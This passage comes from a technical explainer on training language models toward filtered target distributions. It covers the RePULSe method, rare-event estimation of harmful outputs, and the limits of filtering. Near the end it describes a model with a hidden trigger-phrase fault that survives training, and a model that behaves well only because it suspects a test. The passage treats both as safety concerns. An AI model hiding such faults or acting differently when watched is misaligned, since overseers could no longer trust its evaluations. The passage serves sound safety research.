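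where E_bad is the average over the bad target, estimated by reweighting samples from q. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second makes the bad samples less probable. A value of c between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' results are relevant to distributional policy gradients more generally. On realistic tasks, the original algorithm for training q did worse than a variant with the same average update. When all the samples for a prompt were identical, the original algorithm made that text still more probable, which could start a feedback loop. In the variant, the update cancels to zero, much as it would with a baseline. They also tried a target for q that kept only texts scoring below a threshold. It did worse, probably because a batch with no such text provides no signal, whereas a graded score always gives q a direction toward lower-scoring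 text.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

The main experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, which wrote up to 20 tokens per answer, and one with a billion, which wrote up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples. Every method had the same sampling budget, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the other methods.

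RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs than reinforcement learning did, with or without an extra penalty on low rewards, particularly where bad outputs were rarest. It also appeared to resist an automated search for prompt endings that provoke harmful answers, though that test covered only ten prompts.

The work is motivated by failures that occur once in a million outputs, but the evaluation could not measure anything so rare because it drew only 50,000 outputs from each trained copy of the smaller model and 10,000 from each copy of the larger one. In a secondary analysis, the team examined the worst 0.01% and 0.3% of outputs because these had rewards similar to those of bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at very roughly those rates.

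The advantage also depended on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, training converges more slowly, and RePULSe fell well behind ordinary methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect q to be harder to train when the main model starts out well behaved, since there is less bad behaviour to learn from. The method would matter most for such models. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could steal or leak q, which is trained to be harmful.

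RePULSe changes what the main model converges to without stating the new target. The optimum under a KL penalty includes some bad outputs, so reducing them further must lower the average return. A designer who wants fewer bad outputs could instead define a target that excludes them, by multiplying a(x)exp(r(x)/β) by a checker that rejects low-scoring outputs. Searching for bad samples would still help reach that target.

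Three papers from 2026 use similar tools to measure rare behaviour in a model without training it to behave differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The method samples from a proposal distribution that produces harmful answers more often, then reweights the samples. The ideal proposal is a filter target with the checker reversed, so that only harmful answers pass.

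*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains such proposals for more than 300 events on GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For GPT-2 events with a probability below one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples from the proposals were usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If 128 samples were drawn directly from GPT-2 instead, the chance of seeing such an event would be at most about one in 78,000. The error in the estimates is large, but still small enough to distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in ten thousand.

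*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a method that needs no training. It samples from the original model and shifts effort toward promising unfinished texts. The paper notes that at the current scale of use, a one-in-a-million behaviour may still occur thousands of times a day.

These estimates complement the filter target's 1/Z limit on rare behaviour. That limit has little practical use until somebody has measured how often the base model shows the behaviour.

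### What filtering leaves alone

A filter cannot supply behaviour that the base model lacks. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a checker has the same limitation, since it reweights what the base model already does instead of creating new abilities. This is partly reassuring for safety, because the exact target distribution can't contain a dangerous behaviour that the base model never shows. But if the base model never admits its mistakes, filtering for such admissions won't produce any.

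The usual approach is to add the behaviour first, through prompts or supervised training on examples, and then filter. The target then preserves the modified model's distribution, including any side effects of the examples.

Filtering also leaves unchanged whatever the checker doesn't test. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its prompt contains a certain phrase, and no training prompt contains that phrase. Every output passes, so Z is 1 for every prompt and the target equals the base model. After subtracting the baseline, the weights are all zero, so training changes nothing. Because filtering makes the smallest change needed, it preserves a model's hidden faults as well as its skills.

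A wider range of prompts would help with the phrase, but it would not reveal the model's motives. A model could give the same correct answer because it is honest or because it suspects a test, and b(x) would score both cases the same because it depends only on the text. To tell them apart, a checker would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour in situations it cannot recognise as tests.

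### Use in practice

Naver and its collaborators ran the main line of experiments with distributional policy gradients. The largest model they used has 7 billion parameters, and none of the experiments involved a production system at a leading laboratory.

Laboratories have used similar methods. Hubinger and colleagues mention OpenAI's FeedME, which fine-tuned models on outputs selected for high reward. This is the same as the first round of a distributional policy gradient if the outputs come from the base model and the selection is pass or fail. Developers who use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could reweight samples from the base model to see what their implicit target distribution contains before training toward it, unless the penalty coefficient β is so small that a handful of samples receive all the weight.

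For many safety requirements, the strongest alternative is to filter outputs without any training. If a capable model violates a rule once in 1,000 outputs and a checker that uses little compute catches the violations, rejecting them adds about 0.1% to the compute needed for generation and removes every violation the checker detects. Training the model toward the filtered distribution would take more compute and remove fewer violations.
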